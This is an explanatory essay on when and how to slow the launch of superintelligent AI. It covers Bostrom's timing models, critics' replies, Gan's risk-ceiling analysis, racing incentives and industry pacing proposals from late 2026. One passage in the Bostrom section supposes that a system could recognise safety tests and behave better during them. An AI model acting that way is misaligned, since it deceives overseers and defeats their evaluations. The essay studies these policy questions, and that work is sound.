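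Choosing γ also partly means choosing whose preferences count. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few company heads and political leaders will probably decide whether to deploy such systems, and that their careers suggest they are unusually willing to take risks. People in general may be more cautious about extinction than about their own deaths, since a family or a society can survive the death of one member.

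### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Jones finds that the tolerable risk rises sharply if AI also makes people live longer. If AI halved the death rate, life expectancy would double, and someone who cared only about life expectancy would accept up to a 50 percent chance of immediate death. This limit does not depend on γ, because the gain and the loss are both measured in years of life.

Bostrom builds his case for going ahead on this trade. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence cures ageing, so that everyone dies only at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year. They could then expect to live about 1,400 more years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone at once with probability x, launching it now raises life expectancy when:

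(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure compares launching immediately with never launching, so it is a poor guide to policy when people can also wait. Bostrom's next model lets safety research cut the launch risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting has a cost, because people keep dying at 2.5 percent a year before they can benefit. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to:

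(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

In this formula, m₀ is the present death rate (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which the launch risk falls. It gives these waiting times:

| Launch risk today | Research cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
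| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if research reduces the risk quickly, and often pointless for people who will die in the meantime if research reduces it very slowly. The longest waits therefore occur when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow. The risk remaining at launch is 3 percent if research halves the risk each year, 19 percent if it cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, and as much as 69 percent if it cuts the risk by 1 percent a year.

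These dates also depend on other assumptions. With a launch risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth each year, discounting future years at 3 percent lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait shortens to 6.7 years. Reluctance to gamble with one's life lengthens it again. The results in the slow-progress column are much more sensitive to these assumptions. At a risk of 50 percent, the same 3 percent discount rate, with no change in the quality of life, changes "launch now" to a wait of 29 years.

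### A pause once the system exists

The simple model assumes that safety research advances at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers have a system ready for use, because they can then study the real system and get its help. In his fuller model, the risk falls very quickly for weeks or months, fairly quickly for about a year, and then more and more slowly. The best pause usually lasts a few months to a few years. In some scenarios, it is better to develop the system faster so that the period of rapid safety progress comes sooner. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

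In his basic model, when the launch risk is 20 percent, extending the pause by another month is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.16 percentage points.

Developers will not know the launch risk that exactly, so Bostrom also replaces the fixed date with a policy that depends on test results. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 5 or 50 percent. Three passes in a row would raise the probability that it is 5 percent to 87 percent, and developers could launch sooner. Repeated failures would be a reason to keep working. The tests help only if decision-makers act on the results, and they help less if the system can recognise a test and behave better during it.

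A change in the death rate would also shift the best date. If near-superintelligent systems made war or biological attacks more likely, more people would die during the wait. If medicine slowed ageing by 90 percent without superintelligence, Bostrom calculates that people would lose about as much by waiting 50 years for safer AI as they would by waiting ten years now.

### Counting future generations

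All of these results concern only people who are already alive. Bostrom states this restriction and leaves the analysis of future people for later work. Including future people can change the advice from hurrying to waiting for decades.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the one-off risk of launching AGI against the risk that another catastrophe happens first. In the model, waiting is better as long as the chance of a safe launch grows each year by a percentage that exceeds the yearly risk of another catastrophe.

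Suppose the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent a year, and the risk of extinction from launching superintelligence starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait about 38 years, until the launch risk was just under 1 percent. In Bostrom's model, the same assumptions lead to a launch after 9.4 years, at a risk of 19 percent. The launch comes earlier because the model also counts people now alive who would die of ordinary causes during the wait, though their deaths would not threaten the species.

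Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warns that selfish actors should be willing to accept more risk than that, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. For example, a developer who will launch at any risk below 20 percent would keep working at 25 percent. If a borrowed technique cut the risk to 19 percent, this developer would launch, while a more cautious one would have delayed the launch for years.

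Even slight concern for future people can greatly lengthen the wait before launch. A commenter on Bostrom's paper supposed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent of its value each year, purely self-interested people would wait about 9 years, when the risk is 32 percent. People willing to make the 10 percent sacrifice would wait almost 22 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 16 percent.

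### Objections to Bostrom's case, and his replies

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes three main complaints about Bostrom's new paper. First, Bostrom's earlier work stressed the vast number of people who might live in the far future, but the new paper leaves them out at a time when policymakers might act on it. Second, the paper counts wellbeing and mostly ignores what people want. Häggström thinks the average person would not accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Third, nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk. Requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, so Häggström proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

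Critics on internet forums raised similar points. One noticed that the basic model rates a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as a plan to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest very long lives. Most people would find that plan monstrous, yet it would at least leave survivors who could have descendants. Others objected that Bostrom treats death as the worst outcome. If a few owners of obedient machines ruled everyone else forever, longer lives could make matters worse.

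Bostrom replied that he does not believe that only existing people matter. He considers that view one part of a reasonable moral outlook and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the future, so considering only existing people is closer to political practice than his critics suggest. He said the 97 percent threshold shows when a launch would raise life expectancy and does not make such a risk acceptable. He added that a lottery in which someone kills people may differ morally from letting a technology proceed, and that many people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

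These replies answer the charge that the arithmetic justifies a 97 percent gamble. They do less to answer Häggström. Some existing people want their grandchildren to have children, and a model of their interests that leaves out this wish omits something they may care about more than a fifth century of life. The replies also don't address consent. Bostrom's calculation is most convincing as an argument against treating delay as harmless, since about 170,000 people die every day.

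### A cap on danger and a limit on delay

Bostrom and Binder look for the best date to launch superintelligence. Regulators might instead promise the public that the danger will never exceed some level, and promise the developer's country that it won't fall too far behind. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan examines when one policy can keep both promises.

The promises come from proposals that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, in *How to Pace the US Frontier*. It suggested four possible rules:

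- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, with all computing power serving customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent
- a delay of, say, nine months before a company may use a new model for AI research
- a cap on the existential risk that each company may run, for example 1 percent a month, with outside assessors estimating the risk

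In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, researching stronger AI models and researching safety. Computing power doubles every six months. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later AI model. The regulator does not know how productive this research is.

The numerical scenario starts when AI can do all of a company's software engineering and ends when AI beats top experts at virtually everything. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which Gan defines as an irreversible loss of human control. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when the hazard rises to 1.2 a month. A constant hazard that high would give about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within a month.

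The scenario caps the hazard at 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month each. Without any safety research, the hazard from use of the final model alone would be about 57 times the cap. Safety research would therefore have to halve that hazard almost six times. If every chip were used for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the scenario's central estimate of productivity, and the full reduction would take 17.2 months.

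The limit on delay is 12 months, so the company has 18 + 12 = 30 months. The task fits within that time if safety research is at least 17.2 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.57 times as productive as the central estimate. Below that, the company cannot keep both promises under any rule, because nobody can produce the knowledge in time.

Gan then looks for a policy that works in practice. Under this policy, the company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then develops its models exactly as it would have at full speed, only a year later. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so model development that would have taken half of it takes an eighth. The rest can stay on safety research.

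Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the central estimate. At that lower limit, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent for full speed in the central scenario. Customers would lose 13 percent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. The loss would come at the start, when they would have no services for 30 months.

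| Lowest productivity the regulator has to allow for (central estimate = 1) | What the regulator can promise | Loss of service value over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No rule keeps both promises | – |
| 0.6 | Unresolved | – |
| 0.69 | Both, by learning for 12 months (8% risk at this productivity) | 13% |
| 1 | Both, by learning for 7.5 months (8% risk at this productivity) | 4.1% |

Better evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore be very valuable, even if it did not improve the research itself. A regulator who could rule out low productivity could keep the same promises at a third of the cost.

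The case for learning first also depends on whether lessons from weak models apply to strong ones. If safety knowledge loses half its value on the way to the final model, learning first is justified only if research is more productive than the central estimate. If research productivity also triples as models improve, the best time to begin a one-year pause moves from the start to about month nine. This weakly supports Bostrom's preference for a late pause, since the later start lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30 to 27 percent. A late pause can also come after the company has broken the cap, which happens in month 13 at full speed.

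Slowing down without learning anything can be harmful. If safety research has no effect, minimum shares for customers and safety raise the chance of catastrophe in the scenario by about 5 percentage points, and a long delay in using new models for research raises it by 17, because companies spend more months with dangerous models and gain no protection. This is the state risk that also weighs against slow progress in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model.

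A monthly cap is a weaker promise than it sounds, too. A hazard of 0.049 a month for 30 months allows a total risk of:

1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30) ≈ 77 percent

The learn-first policy does much better than this because its hazard stays below the cap for most of the period. To guarantee a low total, a regulator would have to cap the sum of the monthly hazards.

### Judgements in place of measurements

The scenario's main inputs rest on judgement rather than measurement. The 75 percent and the 18 months are the AI Futures Project's estimates. The project also estimated that strict risk assessments would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent, and Gan used that figure to set the central value for the productivity of safety research. At that value, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Nobody has measured this quantity, and there is no obvious way to do so.

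The productivity requirements stayed at 0.57 and 0.69 when Gan repeated the analysis with lower full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, which are closer to what surveys of researchers suggest. But the cap tightened in proportion as the risk fell. If the regulator kept the original cap in a less dangerous world, both promises would be easier to keep. The loss of service value is more sensitive to the assumptions. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months, the learn-first policy gives up 43 percent of five-year service value instead of 13 percent.

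The 8 percent figure is therefore not a forecast of what a year of safety research would achieve. The argument about time is stronger. If the final system has to be many times safer than it would be by default, people need to make it that safe before a deadline, and a promise to do so means little without some evidence of how fast they can do it.

### Rivals who do not slow down

Gan's model includes the rival only as a limit on delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and thinks the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. A developer that pauses for longer than its rival needs to catch up could lose control of the outcome to someone less careful.

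A leader can pause alone within that limit. Bostrom finds this the most attractive type of pause because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But it offers little time because the leading company, by his account, is a small number of months ahead. He also thinks it unclear which company is leading.

Competition can make everyone hurry even if all of them would prefer to wait. Suppose the launch risk is 30 percent now and would be 15 percent after a year's pause. Two developers are equally likely to win if they act alike, and one that races while the other pauses is sure to win. Each values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 0.5 and a catastrophe at 0. The average results for one developer are:

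| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| It races | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Racing gives each side the better result whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.53, although both would get 0.64 by pausing. This outcome depends on how much they mind losing. If each values a rival's safe victory at 0.8, pausing together gives 0.77, while racing against a rival who pauses still gives 0.70. Neither would then want to break an agreement to pause, but each would still need to know that the other was keeping it.

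*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early formal model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, reaches a similar conclusion. In the model, developers can move faster by taking fewer precautions. More teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. The danger also grows when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is in a close race has a stronger reason to skip precautions.

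Agreements between governments could allow longer pauses, but Bostrom lists several other dangers they could bring. Work might move to secret programmes, military laboratories or countries that refuse to sign. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that progress would be explosive once the pause ended. A body strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban might make the ban permanent or become oppressive. He sees more promise in a limited arrangement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

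Inspectors could check some rules much more easily than others. According to Gan, outsiders can detect large amounts of computing power and distinguish training models from running them for customers, but they would have more trouble telling safety research from research that makes models stronger. A company could therefore appear to obey a rule requiring a minimum share for safety research while continuing to race.

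### The first steps towards slowing down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slower progress could give safety work an extra year or two. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

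The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate is probably this low partly because smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic during the delay. The learn-first policy in Gan's scenario delays every milestone by a year, more than a hundred times as long. The 14-day wait resembles the AI Futures Project's proposed rule on using new models for research, but the project's example was nine months.

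By Bostrom's test, a three-day delay at a launch risk of 20 percent is justified if it lowers that risk by just 0.016 percentage points. Six weeks of extra work on security and alignment might well achieve that. In Gan's model, though, most of the benefit comes from moving computing power into safety research, so the value of Anthropic's delay depends mainly on how it uses its staff and chips in those weeks. If each company is waiting for another to slow down first, the announcement may also help by showing competitors that a leading company is willing to do so.

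On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal: companies should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

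With a fixed delay, the date is set and the risk depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. OpenAI's proposal would instead set the level of risk and let the date vary. If safeguards took years to develop, companies would wait for years, and the pressure from anyone outside the agreement would keep growing. The proposal would therefore protect better than a six-week delay if safety research goes badly, but only if all the serious competitors join.

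It also needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about ten, and models that predict better have lower scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expects its use to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without improving its text prediction.

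Kaplan's objection is serious because a limit on the wrong quantity could change how companies build powerful systems without delaying those systems. A broader set of tests would be harder to game, but it would still measure ability, and equally able systems can differ greatly in how likely they are to escape human control. Gan's model caps that risk directly, but for now assessors could estimate it only by judgement.
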